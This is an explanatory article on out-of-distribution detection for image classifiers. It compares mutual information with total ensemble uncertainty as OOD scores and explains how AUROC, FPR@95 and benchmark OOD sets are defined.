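# Out-of-distribution detection with epistemic or total predictive uncertainty, compared by AUROC

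## Unfamiliar inputs and two kinds of uncertainty

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs to a trained machine-learning model that come from a different distribution than its training data. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID). A model built to read handwritten digits will return a digit even for a picture of a shoe, so its users need a warning that the answer is worthless. Most methods compute a numerical score for each input and flag the input as OOD if the score is above a threshold. The model's uncertainty is an obvious candidate for the score, but researchers disagree about whether to use all of it or only the epistemic part, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

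The disagreement also matters for how researchers evaluate uncertainty methods. According to Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), who present *probly*, a software library and benchmark for these methods, researchers most commonly use OOD detection as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. An input from a distribution absent from training is a clear case of epistemic uncertainty, so a good measure of it should be higher for such inputs. If that reasoning fails, many published rankings of uncertainty methods are less meaningful.

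### Why a classifier can be confident about a shoe

For each input, a classifier with K classes computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives K positive numbers that add up to one. These are used as class probabilities, and the largest is the classifier's confidence. A digit classifier divides all the probability among the ten digits, so it cannot assign any to "not a digit".

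A digit classifier shown a shoe could sensibly assign 10% to each digit, but this rarely happens. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which grows so fast that small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. When they fed random noise to a classifier trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Inputs found by deliberate search can produce even higher confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used evolutionary algorithms and gradient ascent to produce images that no human could recognise but that networks assigned to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence.

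*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 100% as almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor. ReLU units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so a network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The scaled input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit. The theorem requires the mild condition that no two classes have the same linear part in a region. It shows that distance from the training data does not guarantee low confidence, but it does not directly cover images, because it requires inputs of unlimited size and pixel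 values have a maximum.

A second cause, unrelated to the exponential, is that training teaches a network only to separate the classes it has. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cars and trucks. Training doesn't teach it what sets a dog apart from both, so if a dog happens to share the features that distinguish trucks from cars, the classifier confidently outputs "truck". Newer and larger networks still have this problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using several scores based on the logits, including confidence and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities spread). A threshold that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images, on average.

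### New classes and changed appearances

"A different distribution" covers two situations. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from training, such as an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. In a covariate shift, the class is known and only its appearance has changed. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite for OOD detection, gives the example of a blurry photograph of a dog. A classifier should still label it as a dog, so the paper counts it as in-distribution and reserves "OOD" for new classes.

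*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) disputes that convention. It describes covariate shifts as a continuum, from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible. When the task is impossible, the prediction should be discarded, so a detector is right to flag the image. Standard benchmarks mostly avoid the dispute by testing only new classes.

Benchmarks also separate near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, from far-OOD inputs, which clearly differ from it. For example, CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a photograph of an apple is near-OOD because it also shows a single everyday object, while a photograph of a house number is far-OOD.

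Zhang and colleagues proposed a formal definition of OOD in which nearly all of the new distribution's probability falls in a region where the ID distribution has practically none. Benchmark builders approximate this by taking a second dataset and deleting the images that overlap with the first. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD sets.

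The line between near-OOD and far-OOD is less clear. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that meaning alone doesn't determine which new classes are close, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Hofman and colleagues kept that grouping in 2026, with SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD and iNaturalist and Textures as far-OOD. The first version of the suite, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), used image style instead. It classed Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes, as near-OOD for handwritten digits because the backgrounds look alike, even though the subjects are unrelated in meaning. Because the criteria differ, a result "on near-OOD data" is hard to interpret without the names of the datasets.

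### A clear 7, a doubtful 7 and a shoe

Suppose a digit classifier receives images of a clear 7, a stroke that could be a 1 or a 7, and a shoe. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of situation in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU). They trained on a mixture of MNIST and artificially generated digits that have several plausible labels, and used Fashion-MNIST as the OOD data.

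Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. If a hundred people labelled the doubtful stroke, some would write 1 and others 7, and a thousand more labels would not change the split. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, the model could learn to recognise a shoe if labelled shoes were added to its training set. Total uncertainty is the uncertainty in the final prediction from both sources. Ideally, the three images would have the following uncertainties.

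| Image | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | low | low | low |
| 1 or 7 | high | low | high |
| Shoe | not defined | high | high |

The doubtful stroke has low epistemic uncertainty only if the training data held enough strokes like it. The shoe, strictly speaking, has no aleatoric uncertainty because, as Mukhoti and colleagues point out, the term describes how labels vary for inputs that the ID distribution can produce. No digit is the right label for a shoe. A program will still compute an aleatoric value for the shoe, and that value has a large effect on how well the total score works.

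The usual way to estimate these quantities is with a deep ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same data from different random starts, whose predictions the user averages. On the clear 7, every member puts nearly all its probability on 7. On the doubtful stroke, every member gives about half to 1 and half to 7, so their predictions are uncertain but agree. On the shoe, with luck, one member confidently predicts 2, another 8 and a third 0. The averaged prediction is spread out for both the stroke and the shoe, so total uncertainty, the entropy of that average, is high for both. Mutual information (MI), the standard epistemic score, measures disagreement between members, so it is high only for the shoe.

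*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty to risk analysis and reliability engineering in the 1990s and 2000s. The distinction entered machine learning in 2014, and in 2017 Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal applied it to deep networks for computer vision.

### The argument for the epistemic score

The usual argument for the epistemic score follows from the table. A person might want to check the doubtful stroke, but it comes from the training distribution, so a detector that flags it as OOD is wrong. The epistemic score can avoid this mistake, unlike a score that is high for both the stroke and the shoe.

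Experiments support the first half of this argument, the complaint about total uncertainty. In the 2021 digit experiment, the entropy of a single network's predictions separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but its values for clothing images varied widely and overlapped with both. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in 2025 with ImageNet photographs that have more than one correct label. Logit-based scores barely distinguished these from OOD images, with an AUROC (the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input) of around 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. Neither result shows that disagreement between networks would do better. Mukhoti and colleagues also observed that standard benchmarks often fail to reveal the confusion because their carefully selected images contain little ambiguity. On such benchmarks, an epistemic score has few opportunities to improve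 on total uncertainty by avoiding this confusion.

### What researchers measured instead

OOD detection began without distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty. A 2021 survey, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" in 2016. Their baseline flags inputs on which a single network has low confidence. It works surprisingly well, given how confident networks are on nonsense. In one test, a digit classifier had an average confidence of 92% on images of typed letters. Its confidence on real digits was usually higher, and a random digit scored above a random letter about 85% of the time. Detection depends only on the ordering of the scores, so it can work even when the probabilities are badly off. Li and colleagues, despite their criticism, still described the baseline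 in 2025 as highly competitive on current benchmarks.

One network gives one set of probabilities per input, so there is no disagreement to measure. A deep ensemble has several networks, whose predictions can be compared. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) repeated the digits-and-letters test with ensembles of different sizes. As they added networks, the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is the total score, rose on the letters and stayed low on the digits. They also computed disagreement, but used it only to inspect examples by eye. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a handwritten 1, and disagreed more on letters that looked less like digits. This fits the idea that disagreement marks unfamiliar inputs, but only partly, because the letter I is as OOD as the letter G.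 Later work has confirmed the value of ensembles in general. In the 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, a deep ensemble clearly outperformed a single network on far-OOD images for ImageNet.

Most of the field kept using confidence or entropy. In the supplement to the DDU paper, Mukhoti and colleagues listed the OOD scores used in ten well-known papers, though they did not claim the list was complete. Six used only the softmax confidence of a single network. Only two tried MI with deep ensembles, and both also reported entropy. The argument for the epistemic score was therefore widely known well before many people had tested it on realistic images.

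In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained an ensemble of five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on nine OOD datasets. On average, the ensemble's mutual information did worse than its total uncertainty, and even worse than the entropy of a single network. The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because a trained network is confident about them.

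Epistemic uncertainty has the better argument behind it as an OOD score, but it often loses to, or at best ties with, total uncertainty, which also includes ambiguity. Papers from 2026 still disagree about its value. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) calls epistemic uncertainty "the more appropriate signal" for OOD detection and reports that MI is the more informative score with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of predictive uncertainty, derives bounds on how much disagreement an ensemble of a given size can express, and concludes that such disagreement cannot reliably separate ID from OOD inputs even under a large shift.

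## Computing total and epistemic uncertainty from an ensemble

The total and epistemic scores for an input are both computed from the class probabilities that the M members of an ensemble output for it, where pₘ(k) is the probability that member m gives to class k. The calculation uses entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) ln p(k), which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so the maximum for ten digit classes is ln 10, or about 2.303 nats.

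1. Average the members' probabilities class by class: q(k) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k).
2. Compute the entropy of the average, H(q). This is the total uncertainty.
3. Compute each member's own entropy and average the results: (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ). This is the aleatoric estimate.
4. Subtract the aleatoric estimate from the total. The difference is the mutual information (MI).

The averaging has to come after the softmax, because averaging the logits instead can make the difference in step 4 negative. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still describes this decomposition as standard for OOD detection.

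### Mutual information as disagreement

The subtraction doesn't make it obvious why MI measures disagreement. A second formula does, and it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution p is from a distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ p(k) ln [p(k) / q(k)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the average extra surprise per outcome when outcomes follow p but a forecaster uses q. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping p and q generally changes its value.

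MI is the average KL divergence of the members from their own average. To see why, split the logarithm of the ratio into two parts. For member m, the first part, Σₖ pₘ(k) ln pₘ(k), is −H(pₘ). The second part is −Σₖ pₘ(k) ln q(k). Averaging the second part over the members turns pₘ(k) into q(k), which leaves H(q). Therefore:

(1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖q) = H(q) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) = MI

MI is never negative because KL divergence is never negative. It is zero exactly when all members output the same probabilities, however uncertain that shared prediction is, and it is at most ln M.

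A case with two classes and two members shows how the scores differ. All values are in nats.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total | Average member entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in every row, so total uncertainty is ln 2 in all three cases. MI differs between them, but it rises slowly at first as the members' predictions move apart. With members at (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the two networks predict different classes, yet 88% of the total uncertainty still counts as aleatoric. MI is large only when members disagree confidently. If every member gives a near-uniform prediction for an unfamiliar image, MI stays low, even though those uncertain predictions would have been a useful warning.

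The name "mutual information" comes from information theory, where it means the average amount that learning one unknown reduces uncertainty about another. Here the unknowns are the label and which member is right. Learning a single label would nearly settle which member is right if they predict 0.99 and 0.01, but it wouldn't help at all if both predict 0.5.

The epistemic score was originally used in active learning, to choose which inputs a person should label next. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) selects inputs on which the averaged prediction is uncertain but the individual models are confident, because a label there rules out the most models. The paper warns that choosing by total entropy can keep selecting inputs whose labels are merely noisy. The same objection is made to total uncertainty in OOD detection,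 although in active learning a correct label exists and would settle the models' disagreement.

Even in active learning, MI has not always outperformed total entropy. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) selected training images with ensembles of five small networks. Total entropy did as well as MI on MNIST and better on Fashion-MNIST.

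### Where the members come from

In Bayesian terms, the ensemble members are samples from the posterior distribution, which is the probability of each setting of the network's weights given the training data. The exact calculation would average over all possible settings, but this is infeasible for a large network, so researchers use a few samples instead. There are three common ways to get them.

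A deep ensemble is the simplest method and takes the most compute. The user trains M networks, stores them all and runs each one on every input. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that M usually stays between five and ten because training takes so much compute. They warn that such a small sample will miss some plausible predictions, which particularly affects the epistemic estimate.

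Monte Carlo (MC) dropout forms an ensemble from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. MC dropout keeps doing this after training, so repeated passes over the same input give different probabilities, and each pass counts as a member. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of image classifiers, computes MI this way. The user trains and stores only one network but still has to run a separate pass for each member.

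The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, which is wider in directions where changing the weights has less effect on the training loss. The user then draws M sets of weights from that distribution. Fitting the Gaussian requires the curvature of the loss, which takes a lot of computation for a whole network, so many users apply the method only to the last layer. The earlier layers then need to run only once per input.

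Dropout and Laplace sampling take less compute than deep ensembles, but their results differ systematically, not just through added noise. Each training run in a deep ensemble can end in a different region of weight space, whereas dropout and Laplace samples stay close to one solution. In the first version of their 2024 paper, Schweighofer and colleagues drew ten members by each method. Averaging a deep ensemble gave better accuracy than its individual members on all four datasets. Individual dropout and Laplace samples were less accurate than the network they came from, and averaging brought dropout back to about the original accuracy but left Laplace below it. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the Laplace samples also had higher MI on ordinary test images, so some of their disagreement probably came from the sampling method rather than from anything unusual about the images.

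The method used to produce the ensemble members also affects how total uncertainty divides into epistemic and aleatoric parts. In 2022, Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them random polygons. Total uncertainty rose with both Laplace members and a deep ensemble. Nearly all of the increase was epistemic with Laplace members, but the deep ensemble's aleatoric estimate rose too, so subtracting it to get MI removed part of the signal. The result of comparing MI with total uncertainty therefore depends partly on how researchers produced the members.

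*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) divides disagreement between models into a part due to which training data was collected and a part due to randomness in training, such as the starting weights. The members of a deep ensemble share the same data, so their MI includes only the part due to randomness in training.

With a single softmax network, steps 2 and 3 give the same number, so MI is zero for every input. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) includes such a baseline, with an epistemic score of zero by construction. A single network's entropy is its total uncertainty, and the formula cannot separate out the epistemic part, so the zero does not show that the network has low epistemic uncertainty. An epistemic score from one network requires a different kind of measure, such as the density of its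 internal features.

### The version for regression

A regression network predicts a number, so the usual decomposition uses variance instead of entropy. Each member outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², which represents the noise it expects in the outcome. The total variance is then the sum of two parts:

total variance = variance of the μₘ across members + average of the σₘ²

The variance of the networks' means is the epistemic score, and the average of their predicted variances is the aleatoric estimate. Suppose two networks forecast tomorrow's temperature as 10 and 14 degrees, each with a variance of 1. Each forecast is 2 degrees from the average of 12, so the epistemic part is 2² = 4. The aleatoric part is 1, and the total is 5.

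Alamri and colleagues prove that the entropy and variance versions are the same identity under different loss functions. In both, the epistemic part is the average divergence of the members' predictions from their mean. This divergence is KL divergence under log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, and the squared difference under squared loss.

The choice matters because KL gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1, so MI gives even more weight to confident disagreement than variance does. For two classes, MI is at least twice the variance of the members' probabilities for one class. In the example above, members at 0.7 and 0.3 have a variance of 0.04, and their MI of 0.082 is barely above the minimum of 0.08. For members at 0.99 and 0.01, the minimum is 0.48 and MI is 0.637.

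### Whether the names fit

Wimmer and colleagues accept the arithmetic but dispute the labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric". Their main example is a two-class problem in which the probability of the first class is unknown. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which is a common way to represent complete ignorance, MI is only 0.193 nats and the other 0.5 nats count as aleatoric, although one would expect epistemic uncertainty to be at its highest. If the probability is known to be either exactly 0 or exactly 1, MI rises to its maximum of 0.693 nats, even though more is known because every value in between is ruled out. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that MI measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

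They also object that MI changes when all the candidate probabilities shift by the same amount. This is true, but the change can be small. Alamri and colleagues calculate that shifting an even spread of probabilities from the range 0.45 to 0.85 down to the range 0.3 to 0.7 lowers MI from 0.030 to 0.027 nats.

One reply to this critique is that conflict is what a measure of predictive uncertainty should capture. In *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) imagine a machine that always lights up the same colour, either red or green, when someone presses a button. Before the first press, the two possible models make opposite predictions. They argue that someone who has to predict the colour should care how much the models' predictions differ, not how many models are possible. The other reply comes from Alamri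 and colleagues, who treat the properties that Wimmer and colleagues demand as choices about the loss function. For example, requiring the score to stay the same under shifts amounts to choosing squared loss. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) makes a similar choice in practice, replacing MI with a variance for each class.

These replies justify MI as a measure of conflict, but OOD detection requires a measure of ignorance. If the networks' predictions for an unfamiliar image vary but only mildly favor any class, instead of being confident and contradictory, Wimmer and colleagues' objection applies in full.

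Their criticism of the aleatoric estimate, the average member entropy, is harder to answer. Each member's entropy also reflects what that member has failed to learn, so the average depends on the number of training images even though an image's true ambiguity doesn't. The average is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true value. In 2022, Wimmer and colleagues trained deep ensembles and Laplace models on growing shares of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In three of the four combinations, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the data increased.

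Alamri and colleagues found a related problem in 2026, on an artificial task whose true probabilities they knew. Networks with only one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the task warranted, even with 20,000 training examples. Making the networks wider removed the excess uncertainty, but adding data did not, so it would usually be mistaken for noise in the labels.

The word "epistemic" has a similar difficulty, because it implies that more data would help, while the formula for MI doesn't refer to future data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) divides MI into a part that more data of the same kind would remove and a part that would remain however much was added. A digit classifier's disagreement about a shoe could easily be of the second kind, since more digits provide little information about shoes. An OOD score should stay high on shoes, so this is not a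 defect for OOD detection, but it does mean that a high MI doesn't guarantee that more training data will help.

### Comparing the members in pairs

Schweighofer and colleagues (2023) traced the problem with MI to its hidden assumption that the ensemble's average prediction matches the true model's. Ideally, epistemic uncertainty would be the divergence between a model's prediction and that of the true model, which generated the data. Because the true model is unknown, MI uses the ensemble's average instead, which can be a poor substitute. For example, if two members predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), their average is (0.5, 0.5). If either member is right, the true model is almost certain of the class, but the average is evenly split.

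Their alternative treats every member as a candidate for the true model and compares the members directly:

pairwise KL = (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(pᵢ‖pⱼ)

Andrey Malinin proposed this quantity in 2019 as a measure of ensemble diversity. For the three pairs of members in the table, it is 0, 0.169 and 2.252 nats, compared with 0, 0.082 and 0.637 for MI. Adding it to the average member entropy gives the paper's new total, which is 0.693, 0.780 and 2.308. Unlike the entropy of the average, this total differs across the three pairs.

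Pairwise KL is the sum of MI and reverse mutual information, so it is always at least as large as MI. Reverse mutual information is the mean of KL(q‖pₘ) over the members, where q is the ensemble's average prediction. MI uses the opposite direction, KL(pₘ‖q). The 2024 paper arranges these measures by the assumptions made about which model makes the prediction and which model stands in for the truth.

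| Epistemic measure | Model that predicts | Stand-in for the true model |
|---|---|---|
| MI | A random member | The average |
| Reverse MI | The average | A random member |
| Pairwise KL | A random member | Another random draw from the members |
| Zero for every input | The average | The average |

Most users of an ensemble predict with its average. If they also treat the average as the truth, as in the last row, the epistemic part is zero and all of H(q) is aleatoric. H(q) is therefore "total" or "aleatoric" uncertainty depending on an assumption that papers rarely state. Schweighofer and colleagues found that the best measure for detecting a classifier's mistakes was one that matched the model making the predictions. That finding doesn't help choose a measure for OOD detection, because the detector has no prediction to match.

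A 2023 study tested the pairwise score on ImageNet, with ImageNet-O as the OOD data. The score raised the AUROC from 0.682 to 0.720 with MC dropout, and from 0.561 to 0.605 with ten versions of one network's last layer. With ten complete networks of different designs, the AUROC rose only from 0.717 to 0.718. The pairwise score therefore helped most when the ensemble members were near-copies of each other, and hardly at all with the kind of diverse ensemble that people would prefer to use.

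Their 2024 experiments suggest why the choice often matters little. MI, reverse MI and pairwise KL ranked CIFAR-10 test images in much the same order. Their agreement was weaker on OOD images, but still among the strongest between any of the measures. Measures that rank images alike detect OOD inputs about equally well.

Pairwise KL also has the practical weakness of being infinite if one member gives a class zero probability and another does not. Alamri and colleagues give the example of two members that predict (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which disagree only moderately. Softmax probabilities are never zero in theory, but a single tiny one can dominate the score, and a computer may round it down to zero. MI avoids this problem because it compares each member with an average that includes that member.

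MI remains the default. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges MI's drawbacks but still uses it, citing its wide use, conceptual foundation and practical success.

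## How an AUROC comparison is set up

Researchers can compute total uncertainty and mutual information from the same ensemble predictions for every test input, then compare how well each separates OOD from ID inputs. They usually measure this separation by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC).

### From scores to an area

1. Train the classifier on ID training data only.
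2. Compute the uncertainty score for held-out ID test inputs and for inputs from an OOD set.
3. Label the ID inputs 0 and the OOD inputs 1.
4. Lower a threshold from the highest score to the lowest, flagging every input at or above it. At each position, record the share of OOD inputs flagged (the true-positive rate) and the share of ID inputs flagged (the false-positive rate).
5. Plot the first share against the second and compute the area under the curve.

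Step 1 has exceptions. Some methods also train on OOD images, which Zhang and colleagues allow only if those images show different classes from the OOD test set. In the first version of their suite, the classes overlapped, which turned OOD detection into ordinary supervised classification. Large pre-trained models are another exception, because their pre-training data may include the "new" classes.

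Suppose four ID inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and three OOD inputs score 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0. Lowering the threshold gives these shares:

| Threshold | OOD inputs flagged | ID inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

The curve is a staircase with one step for each ID input. Each step is one quarter wide, and its height is the share of OOD inputs that score above that ID input. The heights are 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, so the area under the curve is a quarter of their sum, or 0.75.

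Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to pair an ID input with an OOD input. The OOD input at 0.3 scores higher than two ID inputs, the one at 0.8 scores higher than three, and the one at 1.0 scores higher than all four. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, or 0.75. In general, AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Random scores give 0.5 on average, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank ID inputs above OOD inputs.

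If an ID input and an OOD input get the same score, the tie counts as half a win. Ties are rare for entropy but common for some epistemic scores. A single network's MI is zero for every input, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Hofman and colleagues tested a score that is zero whenever all ensemble members favour the same class. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, a ten-network ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.80 with that score and 0.90 with MI.

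### What AUROC does not depend on

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so converting them from nats to bits doesn't change it. The AUROCs of total uncertainty and MI can therefore be compared directly, even though the scores have different ranges. With five networks and 1,000 classes, MI can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats, while total uncertainty can reach ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats.

Any gap between the AUROCs of total uncertainty and mutual information (MI) comes from pairs of one in-distribution (ID) and one out-of-distribution (OOD) image that the two scores order differently. For example, suppose the ID image has an average member entropy of 0.60 and an MI of 0.10, and the OOD image has an average member entropy of 0.90 and an MI of 0.05. Total uncertainty is the sum of the two, so it is 0.70 for the ID image and 0.95 for the OOD image. It correctly ranks the OOD image higher, while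 MI ranks the ID image higher.

AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold either, because it covers all of them. Two scores with the same AUROC can therefore suit different users. If the three OOD inputs in the example had scored 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, each would have ranked above three ID inputs, and the AUROC would still be 0.75. A user could then catch all three while flagging one ID input instead of two, but a user who tolerates no false alarms would catch none instead of one.

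The share of OOD inputs in the test set does not affect the expected AUROC, because the true-positive and false-positive rates are each computed from only one of the two classes. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) mixes ID and OOD images in equal numbers, and the 2026 *probly* benchmark by Hofman and colleagues cuts the larger set down to the size of the smaller one. Discarding images does make the AUROC estimate noisier, though.

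Unlike AUROC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which Zhang and colleagues also report, depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set, because precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. Their ImageNet benchmark has 45,000 ID test images, compared with 5,879 OOD images in NINCO and 49,000 in SSB-hard. A random score would therefore get about 0.12 on NINCO and 0.52 on SSB-hard.

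When a detector is in use, the share of its alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and the detector flags 90% of them but also flags 10% of ID inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 OOD inputs and 990 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so only about 8% of its 1,080 alarms are correct. On a benchmark with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, 90% of its alarms would be correct.

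If 1% of inputs are OOD, this detector can flag at most about 0.9% of ID inputs for at least half of its alarms to be correct. Only the far left edge of the ROC curve, which makes up less than a hundredth of the area, meets that limit. MI could therefore be the better detector where OOD inputs are rare, even if its AUROC is 0.80 and that of total uncertainty is 0.82.

### FPR@95 and its two meanings

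FPR@95 describes performance at a single threshold, but papers set that threshold in opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues, like Paplhám and colleagues, treat OOD as the positive class. Their threshold flags 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs also flagged. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) treats ID as the positive class. Its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs also accepted. A lower FPR@95 is better under both conventions.

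AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive, as long as the sign of the score is reversed too, but FPR@95 can change a lot. For example, an OOD set might have 90% of its images scoring above every ID image, and the other 10% scoring just like ID images. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold has to flag 95% of the OOD set, which includes half of that 10%, so it also flags half of all ID images and FPR@95 is 50%. If ID is the positive class, the threshold accepts 95% of ID images and so also 95% of that 10%, which makes FPR@95 9.5%. The AUROC is 0.95 in both cases.

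The two figures swap if 10% of the ID images score just like OOD images and the rest score below every OOD image. Ambiguous ID inputs can produce this pattern with total uncertainty. The choice of convention could therefore favour one of the two scores, and FPR@95 values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

### What the test sets count as OOD

Most current image benchmarks use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet as ID data. The usual OOD sets are:

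| ID data | OOD set | Group | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | near | objects from other classes |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | far | handwritten digits, house numbers, patterns, scenes |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard | near | 980 classes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection |
| ImageNet | NINCO | near | 64 classes, with every image checked by hand |
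| ImageNet | iNaturalist | far | 110 plant species |
| ImageNet | Textures | far | 47 kinds of pattern |

The list for CIFAR-100 is the same, except that CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses the four ImageNet sets and OpenImage-O, a more varied set of photographs.

All of these sets contain new classes, but the far-OOD sets often differ in other ways too. Yang and colleagues designed their 2022 far-OOD sets to have an obvious change of domain. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, for example, the training images are colour photographs, while MNIST images are white digits on a black background. A score could separate the two by style alone, so a high far-OOD AUROC is weak evidence that the score can detect new classes.

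Specialised tasks need their own OOD sets. Paplhám and colleagues tested a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Their near-OOD images showed drawings, dolls and animals that a face detector had picked out, and their far-OOD images were ordinary photographs from ImageNet and Places365.

Researchers disagree most about whether corrupted images count as OOD. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. In their 2024 benchmark, Mucsányi and colleagues used all the corruptions at severity two as OOD data because they lowered classification accuracy by 27%. Zhang and colleagues regard a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution (ID), so in what they call full-spectrum detection, they add images with changed appearances to the ID test set.

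A blurry photo of a dog is therefore labelled 1 (OOD) in one benchmark and 0 (in-distribution) in the other. If a score rises when an image is blurred, its AUROC goes up in the first benchmark and down in the second. Newer work has not settled on one convention. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) counts corrupted photographs of ships as OOD for a ship classifier. Anyone claiming that MI beats total uncertainty "on ImageNet" therefore needs to specify whether the OOD images showed new classes or were degraded images of familiar ones.

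### ID objects left in OOD sets

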